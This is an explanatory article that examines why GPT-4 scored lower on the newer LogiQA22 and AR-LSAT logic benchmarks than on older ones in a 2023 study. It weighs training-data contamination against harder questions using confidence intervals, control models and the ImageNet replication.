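# GPT-4's lower scores on new logical reasoning and inference tests, and how to tell what they show

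## GPT-4, the tests it was given, and what counts as new data

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Several of the best-known benchmarks for logical reasoning consist of questions from entrance examinations for people. In *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Ability of ChatGPT and GPT-4*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2023) put questions of this kind to GPT-4, a few weeks after the American company OpenAI released the model. GPT-4 did well on two established benchmarks and much worse on two that the researchers considered new to it. The gap could have arisen because the older questions were in its training data, because the newer ones were harder or of a different kind, or because GPT-4 reasons poorly about unfamiliar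 material. Judging between these explanations requires some knowledge of how OpenAI trained the model and where each set of questions came from.

### GPT-4 and its training data

OpenAI opened GPT-4 to paying subscribers on 14 March 2023, and stronger models from OpenAI and other companies have since replaced it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two stages of training. In pre-training, the model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of documents, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually followed more probable. The documents came from public sources such as the internet and from companies that licensed their data to OpenAI. In the second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge the model's answers, and further training makes the kinds of answers they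 prefer more likely. On multiple-choice examination questions, the model did equally well, on average, before and after RLHF. OpenAI attributes the model's examination skills mainly to pre-training, so the pre-training text is the first place to look for test questions.

Nobody outside OpenAI can inspect GPT-4's training data. OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for publishing nothing further about the model's size, its training method or how the company assembled the data. Outsiders therefore have to rely on the knowledge cutoff, the date when a model's main training data is said to end. For GPT-4, the vast majority of the pre-training data ends in September 2021. According to a footnote in the technical report, both the pre-training and the post-training data also contain a small amount of more recent material, which OpenAI does not specify. A text from 2022 is thus unlikely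 to have been in GPT-4's training data, but the cutoff alone cannot rule it out.

When OpenAI searched GPT-4's training data, it found a minority of the problems from the human exams it used to evaluate the model, so it scored each exam with and without those problems and reported the lower result. Parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks for language models, were accidentally included in the training set, and OpenAI left that benchmark out of its results. OpenAI also deliberately included some of the training questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of school math problems, in the pre-training data.

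### Two kinds of logic question

In multiple-choice logical reading comprehension, the model reads a short passage and picks the one option that answers a question about it. Suppose the passage is "Every bus that stops at the harbour also stops at the museum. The number 9 bus does not stop at the museum." The question asks which statement must be true, and the options are (A) the number 9 stops at the harbour, (B) the number 9 does not stop at the harbour, (C) every bus that stops at the museum also stops at the harbour, and (D) the number 9 stops at the station. If the number 9 stopped at the harbour, it would also stop at the museum, but it doesn't. So B is correct and A is false. Option C reverses the first sentence and doesn't follow from it, since some buses might stop at the museum but not the harbour. D doesn't follow either, because the passage has no information about the station.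 Real exam questions are longer, and many ask for something looser than a proof, such as the option that most weakens an argument.

In natural language inference (NLI), the model receives a premise and a hypothesis instead of a passage and answer options. It decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). If the premise is "Maria sold both of her bicycles in May" and the hypothesis is "Maria needed money in May," the right label is neutral, because the premise doesn't say why she sold them, even though many readers would guess that she needed the money. "Maria sold a bicycle in May" would be an entailment, and "Maria sold nothing in May" would be a contradiction. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on six NLI benchmarks as well as the multiple-choice sets.

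Researchers usually report accuracy, the percentage of questions that a model answers correctly. An accuracy score is hard to interpret without the chance level, which is the accuracy expected from random guessing. The chance level is 25% for questions with four options, 20% with five, and about 33% with the three NLI labels.

### The four multiple-choice sets

| Set | Source of the questions | Date of the questions | Size | Options | Chance level |
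|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA 2.0, test set | Chinese civil service examination, practice questions | 2021 or earlier | 1,572 | 4 | 25% |
| ReClor, development set | US graduate admission tests (LSAT and GMAT), practice tests | 2020 or earlier | 500 | 4 | 25% |
| AR-LSAT, test set | Analytical part of the LSAT | 1991–2016 | 230 | 5 | 20% |
| LogiQA22 | Chinese civil service examination | 2022 | 1,354 | 4 | 25% |

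In *LogiQA*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2020) put 8,678 expert-written logic questions online for anyone to download. Hanmeng Liu, who later led the GPT-4 study, was on that team. For the second version, described in *Logiqa2.0 dataset*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023) added newer examination questions and practice questions. About twenty Chinese provinces hold the examination every year, and the papers are public online afterwards. Professional translators then produced a new English version between 20 October and 3 December 2021. Three workers answered each translated question, and if two or more disagreed with the original answer, the translators retranslated it.

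Those dates make LogiQA 2.0 only partly an "old" test. The English wording given to GPT-4 was written after September 2021, when the model's main training data end, but the Chinese originals and the first English version were online earlier. So any copy of these questions in the training data would most likely be in Chinese or in an older translation, and a search for the exact new wording would miss it.

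ReClor is a set of 6,138 questions that Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2020) collected from open websites and books. About 91% had appeared in real sittings of the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) or the Graduate Management Admission Test (GMAT), and the rest came from practice examinations. To stay within fair use under copyright law, the team shuffled each question's five options and deleted one wrong option at random, so each ReClor question differs slightly from its printed source. Most of the questions concern everyday arguments. In one, drivers who always use headlights have fewer collisions than drivers who use them only in poor visibility, yet making headlights compulsory does not reduce collisions. The correct option explains that only very careful drivers use headlights when the law does not require it.

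Yu and colleagues also found that language models could answer some of the questions from the options alone, without the passage, because right and wrong options differ a little in vocabulary and length. The models of 2020 did well on those questions and scored close to chance on the rest. A score above 25% on ReClor is therefore weaker evidence of reasoning than it seems. The GPT-4 study used the 500 development questions because the 1,000 test questions have no public answers. Questions with published answers are also the most likely to be copied into training data along with those answers.

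*AR-LSAT* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses a different kind of question from the same law school test, the analytical reasoning puzzles that many test-takers know as logic games. A game might have seven directors who each sit on one of two committees, rules such as "if A serves on X, then B serves on Y", and a question about which arrangement is possible. The solver has to track combinations and eliminate those that break a rule, but needs no outside knowledge or feel for what makes an argument weak. By the team's count, 42.5% of the games involve putting participants in order, 38.75% sorting them into groups, and 18.75% assigning characteristics such as working days. The 230 test questions share only 40 passages, according to the statistics in *From LSAT* (2021), an article on the same data, so a model that misreads one rule can get several questions wrong.

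Liu and colleagues classed AR-LSAT as out-of-distribution and described it as a new dataset, released in 2022. But Zhong and colleagues drew its questions from nearly 90 examinations held between 1991 and 2016, and *From LSAT* gives the same years. Zhong's team published the dataset's paper, with a link to the data, in April 2021, five months before GPT-4's cutoff. Whether OpenAI's training text included these questions is unknown, but the ReClor team found other LSAT questions on open websites, so these were probably online too. A low score on AR-LSAT therefore cannot count as a low score on questions written after the training data end.

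LogiQA22 is the only one of the four sets that meets that description. The GPT-4 study introduced it as "LogiQA 2.0 ood". *GLoRE* (Liu, Teng and colleagues, 2023), an article on a suite of twelve logic benchmarks, gave it its present name and described it more fully. After the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's earlier chatbot, the team gathered the questions from the 2022 civil service examinations and put them into the LogiQA 2.0 format.

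The new set is more recent than the old one, and it also has much less categorical reasoning (about what holds of all, some or none of a class) and more reasoning with "if", "only if" and "either/or". Liu and colleagues regard the different mix as a merit because it makes the set a better test of performance on unfamiliar data. But it also makes the effect of prior exposure to the questions harder to isolate, since the date and the mix of reasoning change together.

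### Three meanings of "out-of-distribution"

Test data are out-of-distribution (OOD) when they differ systematically from a model's training data. Nobody outside OpenAI can directly compare test data with GPT-4's training data, so outside researchers can only infer that a test is OOD. Researchers also use the term for situations that have little in common.

LogiQA22 has the same format as LogiQA 2.0 but uses later questions from the same examination. If the two sets differed only in date, a lower score on LogiQA22 would suggest that GPT-4 had seen the older questions in training. AR-LSAT differs from ReClor in the kind of question, since the model has to solve constraint puzzles instead of judging arguments. It could fail at the puzzles even if its training data contained no test questions of either kind. The GPT-4 study used the same label for AR-LSAT and LogiQA22, which encourages readers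 to treat the two low scores as the same phenomenon.

The label also covers known questions that someone has altered. A researcher changes the names, numbers or wording of a question and compares the scores before and after. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026), a guide to evaluation, cites the example of Mirzadeh and colleagues, who in 2024 replaced the fixed questions of GSM8K with many controlled variants. GSM-PLUS, which the survey *Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) lists, has 10,552 questions with mathematical changes of this sort. In a logic test, one can shuffle the sentences of the passage, because a valid conclusion does not depend on the order of the facts. Altering questions keeps difficulty nearly constant if the changes are careful. But the new question stays very close to the old one, so a good score is weak evidence of how the model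 would handle a problem from elsewhere.

Questions that count as new because of their date also stop being new over time. Hanmeng Liu's team put the LogiQA22 questions online in 2023, so a model whose training data include later material may have been trained on them.

### Kinds of contamination

A test is contaminated when its questions or answers, or close equivalents of them, appear in a model's training data. How much this distorts a score depends on what the data contained. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) distinguishes two cases. The researchers trained language models from scratch and added to the training text either the text of the test questions alone ("text contamination") or that text with the prompt and the correct answer ("ground-truth contamination"). Exam papers can appear in both forms, as a question sheet or as a practice book with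 solutions.

Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023) argue in *NLP Evaluation in trouble* that exposing a model to the answers to a test set is the most harmful case and completely invalidates the experiment. They consider exposure to a benchmark's training or development questions less serious. It still allows a fair comparison with models whose developers used the same questions, but it undermines any claim to zero-shot or few-shot performance (performance with no solved examples in the prompt, or only a few). One of their examples is GPT-4's score on GSM8K, which in their view cannot be compared with other models' zero-shot scores because OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on some of the benchmark's training questions.

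Contamination can also come from a semantic duplicate, a training item that poses the same problem as a test item in different words. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming. A test question asks for a function that turns a list of lists into one plain list. A training corpus contained a function that does the same job by another method, with hardly any wording in common. Similarly, the Chinese original of a LogiQA question would be a semantic duplicate of its English translation.

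What counts as a duplicate is a matter of choice. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, and they include training items that pose a more general problem. This definition works for programming tasks but is very broad when applied to elementary logic. For example, a passage might say that every book on the top shelf is in the catalogue and that the atlas is not in the catalogue. It has the same structure as the bus question above, as do exercises in any introductory logic textbook. Those exercises could therefore count as duplicates of the bus question, although few people would say that a student who had done them had already seen the exam.

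At that point semantic duplication starts to overlap with something broader, the presence of many examples of the same task. Nwadike and colleagues call it task contamination when a benchmark's training examples appear in the pre-training data, and they give school mathematics as an example. A model that has seen three such problems may have to reason its way through the fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 may solve the next by completing a familiar pattern. Strictly speaking nothing has leaked, since the test questions can all be absent from the data. People also prepare for the LSAT by working through old papers, and their scores still count. The objection matters only when someone treats the score as a measure of general reasoning.

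The cutoff makes it unlikely that GPT-4 was trained on exact copies of LogiQA22 questions, with or without answers. But OpenAI's data may have included two decades of similar material, because earlier papers from the same examination were publicly available online. Spiesberger and colleagues use the term "shallow generalisation" for cases where training on duplicates of some of a benchmark's questions also raises the score on its other questions, but not on related benchmarks. Training on similar questions could have raised GPT-4's accuracy on both LogiQA 2.0 and LogiQA22, in which case the difference between the two scores would show only part of the inflation.

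## What the 2023 study of GPT-4 did and found

Liu and colleagues posted the first version of their study on 7 April 2023, 24 days after GPT-4 went on sale, and the last revision on 5 May. Between the two versions they gained a better way of testing the model, and some of its scores changed by more than fifteen points. GPT-4 scores lower on LogiQA22 than on LogiQA 2.0 in both versions, but the gap is half as large in the revision.

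### How the researchers ran the tests

For the first version, the researchers entered questions by hand into OpenAI's chat website for subscribers. They tested between 85 and 112 questions from each multiple-choice set and did not say how they chose them. OpenAI then gave them early access to GPT-4's application programming interface (API), which lets a program send questions to the model automatically, because they had contributed to Evals, OpenAI's open-source testing framework. With the API they could run every question in each set on the GPT-4 version of 14 March 2023.

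The instructions were to read the passage and the options thoroughly and reply with the letter of the only correct option, from A to D. According to Liu and colleagues, each API call also contained one example, which kept the answers in a form that a program could score. They mention this when describing the ChatGPT tests, but GPT-4 ran in the same framework. Their later article, *GLoRE*, reports the same scores as zero-shot results. That label is wrong if the example included its answer, as such examples normally do.

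The researchers also tested ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) on the full sets. Their baseline was RoBERTa-base, a 2019 language model with only 125 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They fine-tuned it for five epochs, or full passes, on each benchmark's training questions, so it was trained specifically on each type of question. LogiQA22 has no training questions of its own, so RoBERTa's score on it presumably comes from a model trained on LogiQA 2.0.

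For most test sets, the researchers used human accuracies that others had already reported. They had none for LogiQA22, so five co-authors answered 150 of its questions themselves. They averaged 83%, and the best human score on the set was 99%. That average is probably higher than a typical exam candidate's would be, because the co-authors build logic benchmarks professionally.

### The multiple-choice scores

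The table gives accuracy in per cent. The counts in brackets are correct answers out of the questions entered by hand.

| Test set | GPT-4, chat website | GPT-4, API, whole set | ChatGPT, API | RoBERTa | Human average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA 2.0 | 75.26 (73 of 97) | 72.25 | 52.37 | 48.76 | 86 |
| LogiQA 2.0, Chinese version | 51.76 (44 of 85) | 70.56 | 53.18 | 35.64 | 88 |
| ReClor | 92.00 (92 of 100) | 87.20 | 57.38 | 55.01 | 63 |
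| AR-LSAT | 18.27 (19 of 104) | 33.48 | 20.42 | 23.14 | 56 |
| LogiQA22 | 48.21 (54 of 112) | 58.49 | 38.44 | 33.22 | 83 |

GPT-4 scored far higher than ChatGPT on every set in the API tests. It beat the human average by 24 points on ReClor but fell 14 points below it on LogiQA 2.0.

The most important comparison is between LogiQA 2.0 and LogiQA22, which share a format and draw on the same examination. GPT-4 scored 27 points lower on the newer questions in the hand tests and 14 points lower in the API tests. The API figure is more trustworthy and the better one to cite for the size of the drop, because it is based on 1,572 and 1,354 questions instead of about a hundred each. ChatGPT's score also fell by 14 points between the two sets, and RoBERTa's by slightly more, which is relevant to whether the 2022 exams were simply harder.

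The hand tests gave a misleading picture of GPT-4's reasoning in Chinese. In those tests, it scored more than 23 points lower on the Chinese version of LogiQA 2.0 than on the English version, although the questions are largely the same. On the whole sets, the difference was less than two points. The Chinese score rose by 19 points, which is too much to attribute to luck in drawing 85 questions. Either those questions were unusually hard for GPT-4 or something about the chat sessions lowered its accuracy.

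In *GLoRE*, Liu and colleagues suggest that the two methods might disagree because the automatic scoring accepts only an exact match with the expected answer, while a person reading the chat can recognise a correct answer in another form. Strict scoring would lower the API scores, and they are lower on LogiQA 2.0 and ReClor. But they are higher on the other three sets, so there must be another cause as well. For *GLoRE*, the team extended the hand test of LogiQA22 to 150 questions. GPT-4 got 76 right (50.67%), still well below its API score.

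The paper's text doesn't always match its results table. Liu and colleagues write that ChatGPT's 38.44% on LogiQA22 is below RoBERTa's score, but the table lists RoBERTa at 33.22%, about five points lower. They also include AR-LSAT among the benchmarks on which both GPT models beat RoBERTa, although ChatGPT scored 20.42% there and RoBERTa 23.14%. They give ChatGPT's score on LogiQA 2.0 as 53.37% in the text and 52.37% in the table. The table is probably right, because they also describe ChatGPT's lead over RoBERTa as nearly four points. None of these errors changes GPT-4's scores, but the first makes ChatGPT look worse on new questions than it was.

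### Conflicting scores on AR-LSAT

GPT-4 scored 33.48% on AR-LSAT, 54 points below its score on ReClor. This is the study's most striking result and also its least reliable. In *GLoRE*, Liu and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 73.12% on the same test set through the API. They also report 87 correct answers out of 104 when testing by hand, where they had earlier reported 19. They do not explain the change.

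ChatGPT's score on AR-LSAT also rose between the two publications, from 20.42% to 51.49%, and RoBERTa's rose from 23.14% to 30.90%. Their scores on the other four multiple-choice sets are the same to two decimal places in both publications, as are GPT-4's API scores. The researchers most likely changed how they prepared or scored AR-LSAT, since all three models improved on that set and no other.

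*GLoRE* may have used a corrected prompt. AR-LSAT questions have five options, but the instructions printed in the April study list only A to D, while those in *GLoRE* include E. This difference can't fully explain the gap in scores. A model that never answers E would lose only the questions for which E is correct, about a fifth of them if the correct answers are evenly spread. That would lower a score of 73% to about 58%, still far above the April study's 33%. The higher score, reported as 73.12%, also doesn't match any whole number of correct answers out of 230, since 168 correct would give 73.04% and 169 would give 73.48%.

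Another group's results from the same month fit the lower score better. In *AGIEval*, Zhong, Cui and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 20 tasks from human exams, including LSAT questions from the same years as those in AR-LSAT. Some of their prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 beat the average test-taker on the LSAT as a whole, but the team gave the analytical reasoning section as an example of a task that GPT-4 and the other models struggled with. They probably would not have described it that way if GPT-4 had scored 73%, since the human average is 56%.

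Liu and colleagues print an example that gives an idea of the difficulty. Six bays on a loading dock, numbered 1 to 6, each hold a different cargo. Grain has a higher number than livestock, and livestock a higher number than textiles. Produce has a higher number than fuel, and textiles are next to produce. Which cargo cannot be in bay 4? The answer is grain. Textiles come before livestock, so produce, which is next to textiles, must come before livestock too, and fuel comes before produce. Four cargoes therefore come before grain, which must be in bay 5 or 6. Someone solving this on paper would write down the order step by step, but GPT-4 was prompted to answer with a letter straight away. *Lost in the Logic* (2024), an evaluation of GPT-4 and its predecessor on LSAT logic games, gives about five minutes as the time needed to work through one such question by hand.

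Neither AR-LSAT score is safe to rely on, which is another reason to base any argument about unfamiliar material on LogiQA22. The LSAT is no longer a clear weak point for AI, as *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shows.

### The small follow-up experiments

During the hand tests, Liu and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 seemed to become more accurate after about eight questions in the same conversation, even though nobody told it which answers were right. To check this, they drew 20 LogiQA22 questions at random, asked them all in one conversation, and then asked each again in its own new conversation. GPT-4 answered 9 of the 20 correctly in the single conversation and 5 in the separate ones. On 20 natural language inference questions, the counts were 13 and 7.

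A difference of four questions in twenty could easily be luck. Random guessing would also produce five correct answers on average, so on this small sample GPT-4 looked no better than chance at a test where it scored 58.49% overall. The researchers illustrate the effect with an example that shows the opposite. Its passage argues that the law need not treat gun crimes as especially serious because most do not lead to homicide, even though they lead to homicide more often than other crimes do. The task is to find the option with the same flaw. In a new conversation, GPT-4 chose the correct option, B, which dismisses a risk because most of the people who run it escape harm. With the earlier questions present, it chose A, which dismisses a risk because few people belong to the group that runs it.

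There is better evidence that solved examples help. In *GLoRE*, Liu and colleagues added five solved examples to the prompt, and GPT-4's average over the twelve benchmarks rose from 66.34% to 75.83%. This doesn't show whether a model does better after seeing earlier questions without their answers.

The researchers also added "Let's think step by step" to the instructions, a form of chain-of-thought prompting, which encourages the model to write out its reasoning before answering. In the first version, Liu and colleagues used it on 20 LogiQA22 questions that GPT-4 had already got wrong. GPT-4 got 4 of them right, while random guessing would have got about 5. The experiment was badly set up because it included no questions GPT-4 had got right, so the score could not fall.

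In a fairer test in the revised version, Liu and colleagues added the sentence asking GPT-4 to reason step by step to all 112 LogiQA22 questions from the hand test. GPT-4 got 61 right, compared with 54 before. Some answers would probably have changed if the researchers had just asked the same questions twice, and they don't report trying that. Over the twelve benchmarks in *GLoRE*, the gain was smaller, from 66.34% to 68.47%. So asking GPT-4 to reason step by step probably helped a little, but most of the gap between its scores on LogiQA22 and LogiQA 2.0 remained.

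Liu and colleagues also examined the first ten errors that GPT-4 made on LogiQA. They classed four as logical errors, such as begging the question (assuming what one is supposed to prove). In three others, GPT-4 attached a description to the wrong person or thing. In the remaining three, it failed to resolve an ambiguity and chose an acceptable option when the question asked for the best one. The researchers warn that so few errors do not show that GPT-4 cannot reason. The errors also come from LogiQA, where GPT-4 did well, so they cannot explain why it did worse on LogiQA22, a limitation the researchers don't mention. Explaining the lower score would require comparing GPT-4's errors on the two sets.

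### What the researchers concluded

In the abstract, Liu and colleagues write that performance "drops significantly" on newly released and out-of-distribution datasets, though they report no statistical test. They are more careful when discussing the scores, writing "We will not haste to the conclusion" before calling GPT-4's drop "noticeable". In their analysis, they take the drop as a sign that both models struggle with new and unfamiliar data. They do not claim to have found test questions in the training data, and they do not consider whether the 2022 questions might be harder.

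In the later paper *GLoRE*, Liu and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have fine-tuned its models on data resembling the early LogiQA releases. They also suggest that language models may rely on superficial features instead of sound reasoning, since accuracy varies so much between datasets that require the same principles. The scores are compatible with both ideas but don't establish either. The researchers had no access to OpenAI's training data, and a model that reasons soundly but makes more mistakes on longer or more complicated questions would also score unevenly.

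Other publications leave out much of this caution when they summarise the study. The 2025 survey *Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* covers the study in a single sentence, reporting that GPT-4 outperforms ChatGPT but that both struggle with out-of-distribution tasks.

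## Checking whether the new questions were simply harder

GPT-4 scored 72.25% on LogiQA 2.0 and 58.49% on LogiQA22. The LogiQA22 questions may simply have been harder, in which case other test-takers' scores would probably have fallen too. Liu and colleagues published enough numbers for a reader to check much of this.

### Could luck explain the drop?

A test set is a sample of the questions that could have been asked, and a different sample would have given a slightly different score. If a model answers a proportion p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. Intervals calculated this way contain the true value about 95 times in 100.

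GPT-4 answered 72.25% of the 1,572 LogiQA 2.0 questions correctly and 58.49% of the 1,354 LogiQA22 questions, a drop of 13.8 percentage points. The standard errors of the two scores are 1.13 and 1.34 points, so the standard error of the difference is √(1.13² + 1.34²), or 1.75 points. The 95% interval for the drop therefore runs from about 10.3 to 17.2 points, and chance in the choice of questions cannot plausibly explain it.

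The tests that the researchers typed in by hand are much less precise. They show a 27-point gap between the same two sets, with an interval of about 14 to 40 points. On AR-LSAT, 19 correct answers out of 104 give an interval of about 11% to 26%, which includes the chance level of 20%. We can't tell from that result whether the model is poor at logic games or only guessing.

GPT-4's API score of 33.48% on AR-LSAT may not be safely above chance. Its interval of 27% to 40% is above chance, but the formula treats the 230 questions as independent, and they share 40 passages. In the worst case, GPT-4 gets either all or none of the questions on a passage right, so the test amounts to only 40 observations and the interval widens to between 19% and 48%.

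These confidence intervals account only for the choice of questions. GPT-4's AR-LSAT score rose from 33% to 73% between two of the team's publications, which suggests that a faulty prompt or an overly strict scoring program can change a score much more than the choice of questions does.

### Which scores measure the same thing

GPT-4 scored 54 points lower on AR-LSAT than on ReClor, the largest drop in the study. The gap is far too large to be sampling error, but ReClor involves judging arguments, while AR-LSAT involves solving logic games. RoBERTa, which the researchers had trained on each benchmark's own questions, scored 55% on ReClor and 23% on AR-LSAT, the latter close to chance. ChatGPT's score fell by 37 points. Logic games were evidently hard for all three models, including the one trained on them, so GPT-4's low score is little evidence of how it handles new data.

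LogiQA 2.0 and LogiQA22 make a fairer comparison because they share the same source, format and instructions. LogiQA22 has less categorical reasoning, but this probably can't explain the whole drop in GPT-4's score. In 2020, Liu and colleagues sorted the 867 test questions of the first LogiQA by hand and found categorical reasoning in 30.8% of them. If LogiQA 2.0 has the same share, LogiQA22 has no such questions, and the remaining types are about equally hard, then GPT-4 would score 58.49% on the rest of LogiQA 2.0, the same as its LogiQA22 score. To reach its overall score of 72.25% on LogiQA 2.0, it would need 103% on the categorical questions.

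The new mix of reasoning types may still have lowered GPT-4's score by a few points. A researcher could check by comparing GPT-4's accuracy on LogiQA 2.0 and LogiQA22 for each type of reasoning. Five workers labelled the LogiQA 2.0 questions by type, according to the dataset's repository, but the researcher would also need matching labels for LogiQA22 and GPT-4's individual answers.

Translation quality could also differ. The repository describes no check of LogiQA22's translation like the one LogiQA 2.0 went through, and a small error can make a logic question's official answer wrong. For example, Chinese expresses "only if" and "if" with two similar pairs of words (*zhǐyǒu … cái* and *zhǐyào … jiù*), and a translator who confuses them reverses the condition. LogiQA22 has more questions that depend on such words.

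### Did other models fall as far?

If GPT-4 did well on LogiQA 2.0 because it had memorised the questions, a model that had never seen them should do about equally well on the old and new questions. RoBERTa is the best control of this kind in the study. It came out in 2019 and the first English translation of LogiQA in 2020, so its pre-training text cannot have included the English test questions. Any Chinese originals in that text would have been of little use to such a small English model. In 2020, the LogiQA team used a separate Chinese RoBERTa for the Chinese questions.

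RoBERTa's score still fell from 48.76% to 33.22%, a drop of 15.5 points (95% interval 12.0 to 19.1), and memorised test questions cannot be the reason.

Subtracting the control's drop from GPT-4's gives the difference-in-differences, the part of the change specific to GPT-4. It is 13.8 minus 15.5, or about −1.8 points using the unrounded figures, so GPT-4's score fell slightly less than RoBERTa's. The interval runs from 6.7 points less to 3.1 points more. It is probably a little too wide, because both models answered the same questions and tend to miss the same ones, but correcting for that would require their individual answers. In percentage points, at least, there is no sign of an extra drop in GPT-4's score.

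RoBERTa's score may have fallen because the 2022 questions are harder. It may also have fallen because RoBERTa, which was trained on questions from LogiQA 2.0, learned patterns that help most on that set, such as recurring topics, the translators' phrasing, or words that tend to appear in correct options. Yu and colleagues found such words in ReClor.

Some training questions may also be near-copies of test questions. If RoBERTa answered every near-copy correctly and 33.22% of the rest, near-copies would have to make up 23% of the LogiQA 2.0 test set to produce its score of 48.76%. That is a large share, although practice books do recycle old exam questions.

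RoBERTa's training therefore gave it an advantage on LogiQA 2.0, which makes it an imperfect control. Its score and GPT-4's could have dropped by similar amounts on LogiQA22 because RoBERTa lost that advantage and GPT-4 lost the benefit of memorised questions. An easy way to improve the control would be to train RoBERTa on ReClor's questions instead and then test it on both LogiQA sets. It would have no such advantage on either set, so a drop of similar size would point to harder questions or a worse translation.

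ChatGPT's score fell by 13.9 points, but ChatGPT is a weak control for contamination. OpenAI made both models and may have trained them on much of the same text, so if GPT-4 had memorised old exam questions, ChatGPT might have too.

In *GLoRE*, Liu and colleagues also test two openly available models, LLaMA and Falcon, and find smaller gaps between the two LogiQA sets, which they suggest reflect more stable performance across different data. But both models scored around 20% on the multiple-choice sets, which is below chance, so their accuracy could hardly have fallen. A model is useful as a control here only if it scores well above chance on the older test.

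### How the choice of scale changes the comparison

Falls from 72% to 58% and from 49% to 33% are similar in percentage points, but they may not be equally serious. The table gives the losses between LogiQA 2.0 and LogiQA22 on three scales.

| Test-taker | Percentage points lost | Share of margin over chance lost | Log-odds lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 13.8 | 29% | 0.61 |
| ChatGPT | 13.9 | 51% | 0.57 |
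| RoBERTa | 15.5 | 65% | 0.65 |
| Human average | 3.0 | 5% | 0.23 |

The margin over chance is the score minus 25 points. GPT-4's margin shrank by less than a third, from 47.25 to 33.49 points, while RoBERTa's shrank by about two-thirds, from 23.76 to 8.22.

The two losses are almost the same size when measured in log-odds. The odds are the number of correct answers for each wrong one, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. GPT-4's odds fell from 2.60 to 1.41 and RoBERTa's from 0.95 to 0.50, so both nearly halved. Test designers often use this scale because they assume that a given increase in difficulty lowers everyone's log-odds by the same amount. On that assumption, a loss equal to RoBERTa's would give GPT-4 a score of 57.6% on LogiQA22, close to its actual score of 58.5%.

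Plain log-odds ignore guessing. A model that guesses every answer at random still gets about a quarter of the questions right, which limits how far a weak model's score can fall. To correct for this, we can assume that a model either solves a question or guesses at random, and calculate the log-odds of solving it. GPT-4's log-odds then fall by 0.75 and RoBERTa's by 1.33, so RoBERTa's drop is again much larger.

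Whether GPT-4's score fell less than RoBERTa's or just as much thus depends on the scale, but it did not fall more on any of them. If memorisation had greatly inflated GPT-4's score on the older questions, its score should probably have fallen more than RoBERTa's, unless RoBERTa's home advantage was worth about as much. The human average fell less than GPT-4's score on every scale, which is the best support in the study for the view that GPT-4 had a problem of its own with the new questions.

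### How reliable is the human comparison?

The human average fell by 3 points, from 86% to 83%, and GPT-4's score fell by 10.8 points more than that. This difference seems to rule out harder questions as the main cause of GPT-4's drop, although the two human scores come from different people who answered different numbers of questions under different conditions.

The 86% figure for LogiQA 2.0 matches the one Liu and colleagues published in 2020 for the first version of the dataset. They asked three postgraduate students to answer 500 randomly chosen test questions. The 2023 study apparently reused that result, so the students did not answer the same 1,572 questions as GPT-4.

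The human score of 83% on LogiQA22 comes from five co-authors' answers to 150 questions, so its margin of error is about 6 points either way. The interval for the 3-point human drop therefore runs from a gain of about 4 points to a loss of about 10. GPT-4's score fell 10.8 points more than the human score, with an interval of roughly 3 to 18 points. That interval excludes zero, but it accounts only for which questions were chosen, not for which people answered them.

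The choice of human test-takers may matter more. Some of the co-authors who answered the 2022 questions may have seen them while assembling the set. If the co-authors would have scored 93% on the older questions, the human score really fell by 10 points, and most of the contrast with GPT-4 disappears. Liu and colleagues also do not say whether the co-authors read the questions in Chinese or English. If they read the Chinese originals, a poor translation would have lowered the models' scores but not theirs.

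A convincing human control would give the same people old and new questions in random order, without telling them which were which. Researchers in image recognition have done this.

### The ImageNet replication

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and for about a decade it was the standard test for image-recognition programs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* whether years of tuning against the same test images had inflated scores. They built a new test set of 10,000 images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The photographs came from the same website and a similar period, and paid crowd workers checked the labels under nearly the same instructions. The models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set.

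Recht and colleagues divide such a drop into three parts: the benefit a model gets from having been adapted to the particular items in the old test, the effect of systematic differences between the old and new items, and sampling error. The same division works for LogiQA, where contamination would belong to the first part, and differences in difficulty, style or translation to the second.

A single model's drop can't show how large each part is, so the team compared many models from different years. Newer models came after more rounds of tuning on the old test images. If that tuning had inflated their scores, they should have improved less on the new images than on the old ones. Instead, the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each additional point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

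They then showed that the choice of images alone can make a test harder. For each image, they recorded the selection frequency, which is the share of crowd workers who agreed that it showed a given class. They assembled three test sets from one pool of photographs, all correctly labeled. Compared with the original test, average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the set with an average selection frequency of 0.73, fell by 3.2 points on the set with 0.85, and rose by 2.1 points on the set with 0.93. So the choice of images moved scores by about 14 points, as much as GPT-4 lost on LogiQA22. Photographs differ from exam questions, but these results show that a test can become much harder without anyone intending it.

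Copies mattered much less. In CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark that the team also rebuilt, about 8% of the test images were near-duplicates of training images, and most models got almost all of these right. Removing them lowers the score of a typical model with 93% accuracy by only about 0.6 points, while such models lost 8 to 9 points on the new test.

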